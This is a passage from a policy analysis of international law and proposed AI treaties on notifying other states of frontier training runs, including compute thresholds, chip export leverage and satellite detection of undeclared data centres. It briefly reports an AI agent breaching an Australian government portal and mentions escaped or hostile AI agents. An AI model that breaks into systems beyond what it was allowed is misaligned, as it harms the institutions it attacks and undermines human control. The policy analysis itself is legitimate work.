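The opinion is especially relevant to states outside a treaty, because customary duties are the same for all states and leaving a treaty does not end them. The United States would still have climate duties after leaving the Paris Agreement, as a commentary from the University of Auckland points out. A state outside the climate treaties may show that it meets its customary duties by cooperating as members do. Otherwise, it has the full burden of proving that its policies are adequate. A widely adopted AI treaty could eventually put similar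 pressure on non-members, but only if a customary duty concerning AI already existed or grew out of the treaty.

### Whether a training run could meet the threshold

Legal scholars have written little that settles this question. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman 2021) warns that harmful AI systems will not stay within one jurisdiction. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) finds that scholars have neglected the question of who should answer for AI harm that crosses borders. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) makes the most direct argument for a duty. It argues that states must regulate AI under the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the possible damage is serious or irreversible.

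Druzin and colleagues rely partly on a 2001 case about a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required Britain and Ireland to exchange information about the plant's risks. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. If that fear is reasonable, a frontier training run could carry the low probability of disaster that the Commission had in mind. The American AI agent's breach of an Australian government portal is more concrete evidence.

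But the survey concerns AI as a whole over many decades, while the duty to notify applies to particular planned activities. An official would need some reason to think that a particular training run creates a risk, which a developer's own forecast could provide. If a company expected its next model to break into well-defended networks without human help, its government would have what the law of the sea tribunal calls "plausible indications" of risk and could not ignore them.

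A harder objection is that the Court's rulings on notice concern environmental damage, and the Commission's articles cover only activities that cause harm through their physical consequences. A hacked hospital can lead to deaths, but a data centre does not cause them physically in the way that smoke or polluted water does. Druzin and colleagues reply that the precautionary principle has spread from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies. They acknowledge that some scholars would confine the principle to the environment, and that a 2006 trade panel found no authoritative ruling making it a general rule of law. The 2025 opinion strengthens the principle considerably, but only for environmental harm.

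An older case offers a way around this limit. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and in 1949 the Court held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships. It based the decision partly on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. This duty covers more than pollution, but it depends on the state knowing of an actual danger. It therefore supports a warning about an escaped or hostile AI agent much better than advance notice of a training run that may turn out to be harmless.

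Neighbours must hear about a reactor before construction, even though an unfinished reactor does not harm anyone. Supporters of notification can give this example when opponents argue that training a model does not usually harm anyone because the danger comes from what people or the model do later. The comparison is imperfect because a reactor's owner remains responsible for running it, whereas misuse of an AI model often depends on the choices of strangers. The comparison works best for models that cause harm while the developer is still training or testing them.

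It is also unclear which states should receive the notice. Pollution from a pulp mill flows to a particular neighbour, but an AI agent could attack computers anywhere. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Bilateral Notification and Consultation* (2026) argues that the climate opinion extended the duty beyond pairs of neighbouring states, because states owe their climate duties to the whole international community. That reading would suit AI, but the article notes that other scholars read the opinion more narrowly. The Espoo Convention would be a poor basis, since it excludes effects that are "exclusively of a global nature".

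Customary international law probably does not require advance notice of an ordinary frontier training run today. The case for a duty to notify is stronger when a government has specific evidence that a planned model could cause grave harm abroad, though no court has yet extended the duty that far. Another state could not easily obtain a ruling against the United States or China, because neither accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. The UN General Assembly could request an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change in March 2023. The climate opinion took 28 months and was not binding, but it clarified the legal obligations of states outside the climate treaties.

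A state's duty to investigate risks may matter sooner than its duty to notify other states of them. Under the climate opinion, states must seek the scientific information needed to assess a danger, as far as their capabilities allow. If the same standard applied to AI, the American government could not excuse failing to notify other states by citing the repeal of its own reporting rule.

### Notice of the building instead of the run

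Data centres can also cause ordinary environmental harm, which existing law covers. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* examines 247 large projects announced between 2018 and 2025 and applies the rules on cross-border harm to their environmental effects. The Espoo Convention does not list data centres, but it does list gas plants with 300 megawatts of heat output, enough to power roughly 100,000 H100 chips. If such a plant were planned near a border and its pollution was likely to cause significant harm on the other side, the neighbouring state would be entitled to a notice. That state would learn about the chimney and the cooling water and could infer the rough size of the cluster, but the notice would not have to mention any AI model.

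### Adapting consultation to training runs

A treaty could apply Espoo's procedure to AI without waiting for the customary duty to expand, but it would need a different deadline. Espoo requires a state to notify affected states no later than it informs its own public. Developers rarely announce training runs in advance, so under that rule notice might not be due until the model's release. The deadline could instead run from the day the home government learns of the plan. The EU's notification duty on companies already makes this possible for some models.

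The Espoo Convention requires notice only if a project is on its list and is likely to cause significant harm. Britain sent no notice about Hinkley on the ground that such harm was unlikely. As a second change, an AI treaty could require notice of every training run above its compute threshold and let states argue about the danger during consultation.

Speed is a bigger difficulty, because the Commission's six-month waiting period is nearly twice as long as a 100-day run, and the Nord Stream procedure took years. Governments could consult about a large cluster while a company builds it, or once a year about a developer's planned runs, and still give a short notice for each run. The climate opinion gives this approach some support, because it lets states assess emissions through general procedures that cover many activities.

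Even then, governments would hold back much of what their rivals most wanted to know. Both the Espoo Convention and the Commission's articles let states withhold commercial secrets and information that affects national security, and a frontier model usually involves both. An Espoo inquiry commission judges the likely effects of a known project, so it could help when two governments disagree about the danger of a run they both know about. It would be much less useful to a state that suspected a secret run, because it has no power to search for one.

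## Proposed AI treaties and their terms for states outside

Researchers have drafted several treaties that would oblige states to give notice of training runs. Three detailed designs use notice very differently. A draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, would require states to report even small runs and wait for American and Chinese approval. Under Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, states would declare their chips and open their training centres to one another. Haydn Belfield's proposal would leave the notices to each developer's home government, but would let a state import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified that state's rules.

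### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty of 15 articles. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The paper argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt, and cites an open statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a similar ban.

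The draft allows training runs below 10²² FLOP without notice and bans runs above 10²⁴. Before any run between those limits starts, a state must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, an international secretariat. The report includes all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and the secretariat's staff must have supervised access to all the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. Either group can refuse or demand changes, and the secretariat can pause the run later if the model shows worrying abilities.

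Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a Portuguese-language model with 5 × 10²² FLOP. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do this in about five weeks. Brazil would have to report the run, show the data to the secretariat, and host inspectors from two foreign powers, either of which could stop the run. An American company would also need China's approval. The proposal would therefore require approval as well as notice, even for runs thousands of times smaller than the largest.

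The secretariat also keeps a register of clusters. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member must declare every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and must then update the list at least every 90 days. The secretariat must pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments, but it has no such duty to other members.

#### The two states in charge

An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its only initial members are the United States and China. These two states appoint the head of the secretariat, pay its regular budget, and can amend the treaty without a vote by anyone else. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that no AI agreement can work without both countries and that a small council can act quickly. They leave room for other powerful states to join the council.

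The Council decides by consensus, so each of its two members can block decisions against itself. Members can request an inspection of a suspected secret site, and if the Council approves, the host must grant access within 24 hours. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Texas, and China one in Inner Mongolia. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The draft partly compensates by placing inspectors at declared sites and leaving both countries' intelligence services free to investigate. The Council could still impose formal penalties on Canada or Brazil much more easily than on the United States or China, which have most of the chips.

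#### What the draft does to non-parties

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a state outside the treaty, and would need permission to sell it other advanced chips. Sales of AI chips to members would normally be approved. A non-party could still rent chips in a member state, where monitors would check that it was not using them for a banned training run.

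Members could also impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, Article XII would allow them to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities when they had credible evidence that any state, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence. Under the draft, this aim is presumed whenever unauthorised development exceeds the treaty's limits. A non-party that trained a model with as much compute as China's DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could in principle become a target, though any action would have to be necessary and proportionate.

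Members could promise one another not to retaliate after such a strike, but that promise would not bind a non-party. The threat of a strike might also make governments hide their facilities, as Iran's experience with declared nuclear sites suggests.

Scher and colleagues accept these costs because they think a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. On this view, the treaty eventually fails if any country stays outside it. A treaty that only required notice of training runs could tolerate a few outsiders, because its members would still learn about one another's runs.

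A state leaving the treaty must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. If the United States left, it would have to give up Colossus 2 and every other major site, but no foreign government could force it to do so.

#### Notices before limits

The part of the MIRI proposal most useful for a notification regime is an appendix in which Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path to the full treaty. The United States and China begin with a joint declaration and limited disclosures. In the second stage, they set up a secure channel and give advance notice of major training runs above an agreed threshold. They also exchange confidential information every year about their most consequential systems and the location and capacity of their data centres. Other countries start to disclose voluntarily how many data centres and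 large models they have. Binding limits come only in later stages.

This second stage has two tiers, with more capable states doing more. Their notices would still be voluntary, but a common reporting format would let other states copy the arrangement. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resembles its first step, although the channel does not cover training runs.

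The goal of an eventual ban could make the early steps harder to accept. A government that opposes a ban may refuse even a harmless notice if the notice's supporters describe it as the second of six stages towards one.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Its central deal, Plan A, relies less on notices of particular training runs than on knowing at all times where the chips are and how they are being used.

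In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, calls the declared centres "whitesites" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Foreign auditors would check that the monitoring equipment there is working, and others in the chip factories would make sure that new chips go only to whitesites. The United States and China could then each see what at least 98.5% of the other's chips were doing.

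The remaining 1.5% could still support a large training run. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.5% would be about 30,000. At a third of their rated speed, they could complete a run of about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, which is 17 times the European threshold but only a third of the largest known run.

Training centres would also publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Centres that serve customers would stay private. Kenya's government would therefore learn as much about an American training run as China's would, whether or not Kenya had joined. This proposal would give small states more information than any other, but it would also require leading developers to give up the most secrets.

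The deal would start with the United States and China and later take in every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, would matter more to the deal than many larger countries. Each government would regulate its own companies. A state that refused to join would presumably receive no new chips, because the factories would send them all to monitored sites. A small member could hope for a leading company of its own, since the plan is for developers in several countries to reach similar levels of capability.

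#### How the members settle a disagreement

In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for an AI system to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators consider the method safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until both countries agree to a ban. More generally, a practice is banned everywhere if most countries, weighted by bargaining power, think it unsafe. Throughout the bargaining, each side could destroy the other's AI chips if it accepted the loss of its own, a threat the scenario compares to nuclear deterrence.

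*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan is only half an agreement because it lacks an adequate way to settle disputes. The essay argues that treaties normally limit what states bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does for tariffs, and that a government would want to know how it could settle an argument before it let a rival cripple its economy. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure, but thought that openness and deterrence would be better than the present situation even without one.

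The reply works better for openness than for deterrence. Two governments can exchange information without agreeing in advance what to do about it, as the United States and Russia do with missile launches. Destroying each other's chips is much riskier without rules. The critic points out that radar can detect a missile, but experts would argue over whether an AI project had become dangerous. A state might also destroy its rival's chips for a reason unrelated to AI, for instance because its own economy depended less on chips.

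The same essay warns that monitoring could let governments read almost everything people ask an AI system. The author who replied thought the plan would still work if a much larger share of customers' use stayed private. A regime limited to training runs would avoid most of this problem if auditors could tell a training centre from one that serves customers.

#### If the deal breaks down

The plan slows software improvements while the chip supply keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that total computing power would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, developers could advance far faster than they could have without it. The undeclared 1.5% would also grow, unless auditors got better at finding it.

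Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's individual authors put the chance of it happening at 3–15%, and that their analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips, which would slow software improvement. That version would leave less computing power for a race if the deal failed. A simple exchange of notices would add no chips, so its collapse would return states roughly to where they had started.

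### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that domestic law first require companies to notify their own government before a frontier run, much as US Executive Order 14110 then did. Governments could later require a risk assessment, and eventually require companies to get approval. Large data centres would report their usage, and auditors would inspect them to check for secret runs.

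An International AI Agency would bring these national systems into line with one another and monitor them. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would also promote research and share the benefits of the technology. To give states an incentive to take part, a Secure Chips Agreement would bar any state without a certified system from importing the most advanced chips.

If Malaysia wanted 50,000 such chips for a new data centre, it would first have to pass a law requiring notice of large runs and show the agency that its regulators applied it. A Chinese developer that then rented the site would have to notify Malaysia. The scheme therefore places a clear duty on the state where the chips are.

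A certificate would assure other governments that a competent regulator knew about each run, but they might never learn its date or size. American developers would like that confidentiality. The certificate would do little to reassure a rival that distrusted the regulator, because a government can apply its law carefully to private companies and still hide a run of its own.

Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades and stresses that the plan assumes frontier training will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. A run in 2030 might use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. If better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, made large computing clusters unnecessary, control over advanced chips would be much less effective.

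| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Belfield's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states or developers declare | Runs above 10²² FLOP, with code and data, and clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Nearly all AI chips, and the methods used in training centres | Frontier runs and large data centres |
| Who receives the information | A secretariat, which passes it all to the United States and China | The rival's auditors, and the public for training methods | The home government, with an agency checking the system |
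| Who may refuse a run | American or Chinese inspectors, or the secretariat | The home regulator, under pressure from other states | The home regulator, at a later stage |
| What a non-party loses | Chips and chipmaking machines, with a risk of attack | Probably new chips | Imports of the most advanced chips |
| What a small member gains | Monitored chips, but no vote on the rules | Published research and room for its own companies | Chips and a share in the agency's benefits |

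### Whether allies or rivals should agree first

The MIRI and AI Futures Project designs both start with the United States and China, and neither can begin if either country refuses. Belfield's design could still begin if one of the two refused. It would grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes that in 2024 included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, several European countries and the EU's AI Office, but not China. Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the frontier runs. Agreements with adversaries are the last of that project's five phases.

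The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on the same network. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends this treaty after reviewing earlier proposals. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and the network of institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. This goes well beyond notice, since the institutes would have to know about a run early enough to stop it. While China remained outside, a group of mostly American allies would hold that power, and a Chinese developer would have little reason to obey it.

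Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also puts coordination among democracies before global coordination in the 2026 essays on pacing the frontier. Starting with democracies is attractive because the five best-resourced developers are all American. A few allied governments could cover most of the largest known runs and test their forms and deadlines before dealing with a rival.

The second step is the weaker one. China refuses to join the Hague Code on missiles partly because established missile powers wrote it, and would probably object to an AI agreement that democracies had finished without it. American developers might also resist the first step if they had to disclose their plans and Chinese developers did not. An early allied agreement would have a better chance of expanding if it left open the points that matter most to Beijing, such as who receives the notices and how much information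 about chips they contain.

### Thresholds in competing proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set a compute threshold. The MIRI draft has the lowest, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a ban at a threshold ten times higher. Anthony Aguirre proposes licensing large runs and banning still larger ones, as do Miotti and colleagues. The other four papers, by Wasil, Harack, Baker, and Scher and Thiergart with their respective colleagues, focus on verification and do not specify a threshold.

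| Proposal | Reporting, monitoring or licence above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| The four papers on verification | Not set | Not set |

The thresholds for the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scholefield and colleagues show that older proposals varied even more. Miotti and Wasil suggested regulating models above 10²¹ FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti's later proposal with others sets its licence threshold 10,000 times higher than his proposal with Wasil. None of these thresholds is based on an agreed measure of danger.

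The choice of threshold affects which states have anything to report. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 count, developers in only four countries had models that met a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas any country with a well-equipped university could have models that met one of 10²². Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need a licence under Miotti's and Aguirre's plans, but neither would ban it. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would pass the ban threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP about five months after Grok 4.

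#### Whether the thresholds are too low

The MIRI limits would have stopped ordinary commercial work. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous. They argue that setting a limit too high could be disastrous, while setting it too low would mainly mean missing out on benefits. They also want a margin to allow for better algorithms. The secretariat could exempt safe uses, such as medical research or self-driving cars, and members could revise all the numbers.

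The draft treaty estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without notifying anyone. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. This restriction would be much harder to negotiate and police than a requirement to give notice of training runs.

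Belfield expects the threshold to move the other way, rising over time so that it covers only the few largest systems. That keeps the burden small but leaves out systems with capabilities that were once at the frontier. A rising threshold suits a state that wants warning of the next leap in capability, but a state that fears terrorists with a capable model needs to hear about ever smaller runs.

A notification treaty could reasonably set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers who sell in Europe already calculate whether they will cross it, and two of the four proposals with thresholds use it for their licences. A threshold of 10²² FLOP would overwhelm the secretariat with notices about harmless models and burden small states out of proportion to the risk.

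Members would also need a way to change the threshold. Miotti and Wasil propose a review at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest one every couple of months. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the secretariat could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. Smaller members could therefore have new duties overnight without a vote on them.

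### A trap for the follower or a gift to the leader

Belfield's plan gives Chinese officials the most reason to suspect a trap. The United States and its allies, which control most of the chip supply, would build the agency from their own institutes and negotiate with rivals last. China would have to accept outside certification to buy hardware from the countries it is trying to overtake. Giving China an equal say in the certifying body would answer part of the objection, but the United States would then have to let China help decide who receives American chips.

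The MIRI draft is open to the opposite complaint. Its common limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would make America's extra chips almost useless for training, and China would gain a veto over American runs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American lead, but they think a government that understood the danger would accept this, because a lead is worth nothing if the winner loses control of what it builds. They also acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree.

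Plan A assumes that China will want a deal because it fears falling behind. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts this, putting the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and listing many fields, from batteries to industrial robots, in which China is ahead. A confident power may see no need for such an invasive agreement. A reply to the essay concedes that a Chinese recovery would weaken China's motive, but points out that it would strengthen America's, since the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal.

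An agreement needs both sides to want it at the same time, but whenever one becomes keener, the other may well become less so. The best time to agree might be when neither is sure which is ahead. Exchanging notices of training runs requires less shared interest than halting them, because each side keeps its chips and its freedom to train. Both sides could also start with the same duties, such as giving the month and FLOP range of each run, even though the American notices would describe larger runs.

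More broadly, Friedman argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. This criticism also applies to the MIRI draft, though its appendix offers smaller steps that governments could take without accepting its view of extinction.

### Chip access as leverage

All three designs depend to some degree on withholding chips from outsiders, which is possible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the sensitive nuclear goods under international control, whereas one to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, three firms make the specialised memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors.

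Few proposals cover non-parties in detail. Only three of the eight in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include export controls on AI chips. Only the MIRI draft deals with non-parties that rent chips through the cloud, and its commentary treats a ban on such rentals as optional. A non-party barred from buying AI chips could therefore often rent similar ones abroad, as Chinese companies already do.

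#### States that want American chips

The United States has tried making access to chips conditional on following its rules. The Biden administration's diffusion framework of January 2025 capped chip exports to most countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that its aims included keeping frontier training in the United States and trusted partner countries, and tying others to American standards. Large American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their computing power in the country. To qualify for a special licence, a cloud provider also had to show how it would limit Chinese equipment in its data centres. Washington could have made reporting training runs a condition of such a licence. The next administration rescinded the framework, so a country that had changed its laws to qualify would have lost the reward.

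Licences for approved operators could also require notification of large training runs. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes a voluntary programme that lets operators receive advanced chips after they accept strict compliance measures. A similar licence could require the operator of a data centre in the Gulf to notify Washington of large runs, without a treaty or new local law. The host government and other states would not be notified unless the licence also required the operator to send them copies.

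Leverage of this kind is strongest over states with money and ambition but few chips. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have made agreements that combine Gulf funding with American technology. Many American allies are in a weaker position. In May 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), while Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major cluster in operation. Such countries might gladly promise to report large training runs in exchange for a secure supply of chips. Most of them would have few such runs to report until the chips arrived, so a treaty could establish the duty before a domestic industry existed to oppose it.

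#### China

The same offer is much less persuasive to China. It already faces export controls, so the threat of them would persuade it to join only if membership brought chips that it can't buy now. But American policy was moving the other way in November 2026, when the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies were also ordering few of the chips that they were still allowed to buy. Those chips may be worse than the ones the companies want, in which case better ones could still tempt them. But the Chinese government is unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in return for more of the chips that its companies are barely ordering.

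China nevertheless needs chips. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that export controls and limited capital were holding back Chinese developers. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But Beijing can reduce this need in other ways. Smugglers already supply many of China's chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a Chinese supply chain makes some notable AI chips. Each restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy domestic chips, which weakens the threat over time.

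Enforcement also depends on supplier countries with their own interests. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American export controls of 2022 drew Japan and the Netherlands into the competition against their will, and that both countries still resist parts of those controls. If they suspected that a treaty served only American interests, they might apply its export rules half-heartedly.

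#### The United States

Outside states could hardly use the chip supply to make the United States comply. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory refuse to supply a country that hid its training runs, but Taiwan relies on American military support, and American companies design most of the chips that TSMC makes. Controlling chip access therefore gives a treaty the most power over states that train few large models, some power over China, and almost none over the United States, which has the largest runs.

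Belfield's condition may therefore suit an agreement with states that import their AI hardware. But including it in an agreement between the United States and China would revive the dispute over chip exports that derailed the Geneva talks.

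## Detecting a training run that nobody declared

Treaty members can withhold chips from a state that hides its training runs only if they detect the runs. Their chances of detecting a run depend heavily on its size. A run as large as Grok 4's needs a site that draws as much power as a small city, while a run of 10²² FLOP needs two ordinary AI servers.

### How many chips a run needs

This estimate assumes that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. That speed is about a fifth of an H100's rating in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format that most frontier runs use. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could complete it with 30,000 chips in 96 days, drawing 42 megawatts (MW) throughout. The chip-days and energy needed for other runs are proportional to their total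 FLOP.

| Size of run | Chip-days | One way to carry it out | Power | View from a satellite, if the run has its own building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (about Grok 4's size) | 14.5 million | 150,000 chips for 96 days | 210 MW | Obvious |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 30,000 chips for 96 days | 42 MW | Recognisable |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 3,000 chips for 96 days | 4.2 MW | Easy to miss |
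| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29,000 | 300 chips for 96 days | 420 kW | Like an ordinary commercial building |
| 10²² FLOP | 290 | 16 chips for 18 days | 22 kW | Nothing |

These are rough figures. A developer that reached a third of the rated speed would need about 18,000 chips for the 10²⁶ run instead of 30,000.

Satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A site of that size could complete a run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 96 days. Outsiders therefore have a fair chance of noticing a building built for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but could easily miss one built for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold. The cooling units at a 1,000-chip facility look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip facility fits in a 12-metre container. Sixteen chips could complete a run of 10²² FLOP, the reporting limit in the MIRI draft,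 while using about as much electricity as 20 American homes.

An American or Chinese developer with a large site could easily carry out an undeclared run in a building that everyone already knows about. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two days and one of 10²⁵ in under five hours. Huawei's Horinger site would need 36 days for the larger run.

#### Newer chips and several sites

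Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the run that draws 42 MW today would draw 10 MW in about three years. Power draw depends as much on the type of chip as on the year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that this American site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. The equivalent of 30,000 H100s would draw about 36 MW there now and 13 MW in 2028. At Horinger, which uses Huawei's less efficient chips, it would draw about 63 MW, so for now a Chinese run on domestic chips is easier to detect than an American run of the same size.

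The largest sites are meanwhile becoming easier to notice. The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Outsiders will therefore be better able to follow the leading developers but will find it harder to police a fixed threshold.

Developers can also spread a run over several sites, as Google did for its early Gemini models. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres, each drawing about 6 MW. If this raised the cost by 30%, a state could still afford it. The 30,000-chip run would fit into six sites of 7 MW, each too small for satellites to detect reliably. It is still uncertain how well training would work across many distant sites, but with even modest progress, inspectors would have to watch far more buildings.

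### Finding large data centres

Computing hardware is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it takes up a lot of space and power, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. In images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, analysts can count the fans on each cooling unit. They use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the site can shed, and from that its power. They then estimate the number of chips from the site's power and the type of chip the owner probably installed.

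This needs no consent from the host state, as Horinger shows. Analysts estimated that four of its buildings had 286 MW of cooling, and compared this with 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI concluded that the first building was operating in June 2025, partly because its fans were visibly turning. Land clearing had begun 20 months earlier, so a foreign government watching the site would have had more warning than any notice of a training run is likely to give. Future sites may give less warning, since Envision built the first 120 MW of its Galaxy campus, in another part of Inner Mongolia, in less than a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*.

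Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80% of the time. Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Estimates of computing power are even less certain, because images taken from outside don't show which chips are inside.

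Satellite images are much better for following a known site than for discovering one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing one campus is cheap, but covering all of Inner Mongolia once would cost about $18 million even at the lowest price. Free European images, at ten metres per pixel, can narrow the search by showing newly cleared land.

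Images can also expose a false statement. On 21 April 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. A foreign aircraft would need a country's permission to enter its airspace, but the Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite images could also have shown the turbines.

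#### Electricity and sales records

A data centre's demand for electricity is high and varies little between day and night. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit any site with unusually high consumption, and expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. But the records belong to utilities in the host country, and a country that is not a party to the agreement can tell its utilities not to cooperate. The records are also ambiguous, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can have similar demand, and there are many large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW worldwide. Sites with their own power plants may be missing from utility records. Envision, for instance, wants its own wind farms to supply more than 60% of the electricity for Galaxy's first two phases.

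Chip sales are a better guide to how much hardware could be hidden. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would only weakly limit secret runs, because a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. Sales records are also incomplete because companies often don't publish exact figures, so Epoch has to rely on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

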